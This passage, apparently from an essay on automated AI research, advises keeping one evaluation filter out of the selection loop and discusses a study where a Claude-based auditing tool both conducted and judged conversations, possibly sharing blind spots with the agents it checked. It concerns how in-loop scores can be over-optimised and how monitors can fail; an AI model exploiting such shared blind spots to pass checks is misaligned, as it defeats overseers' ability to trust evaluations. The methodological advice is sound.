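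The operator should also keep one filter out of the loop. Once its scores help decide which ideas survive, it is part of the selection and the operator needs another. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the hidden benchmark helped choose the methods for the final tests, which left Petri as the independent check. But Petri used a Claude model both to conduct the conversations and to judge them, so it may have shared blind spots with the agents. For research proposals, the held-out filter could be an experiment or a reviewer who has not seen the earlier scores. If the held-out scores stop improving while the scores inside the loop keep rising, the operator should stop selecting.
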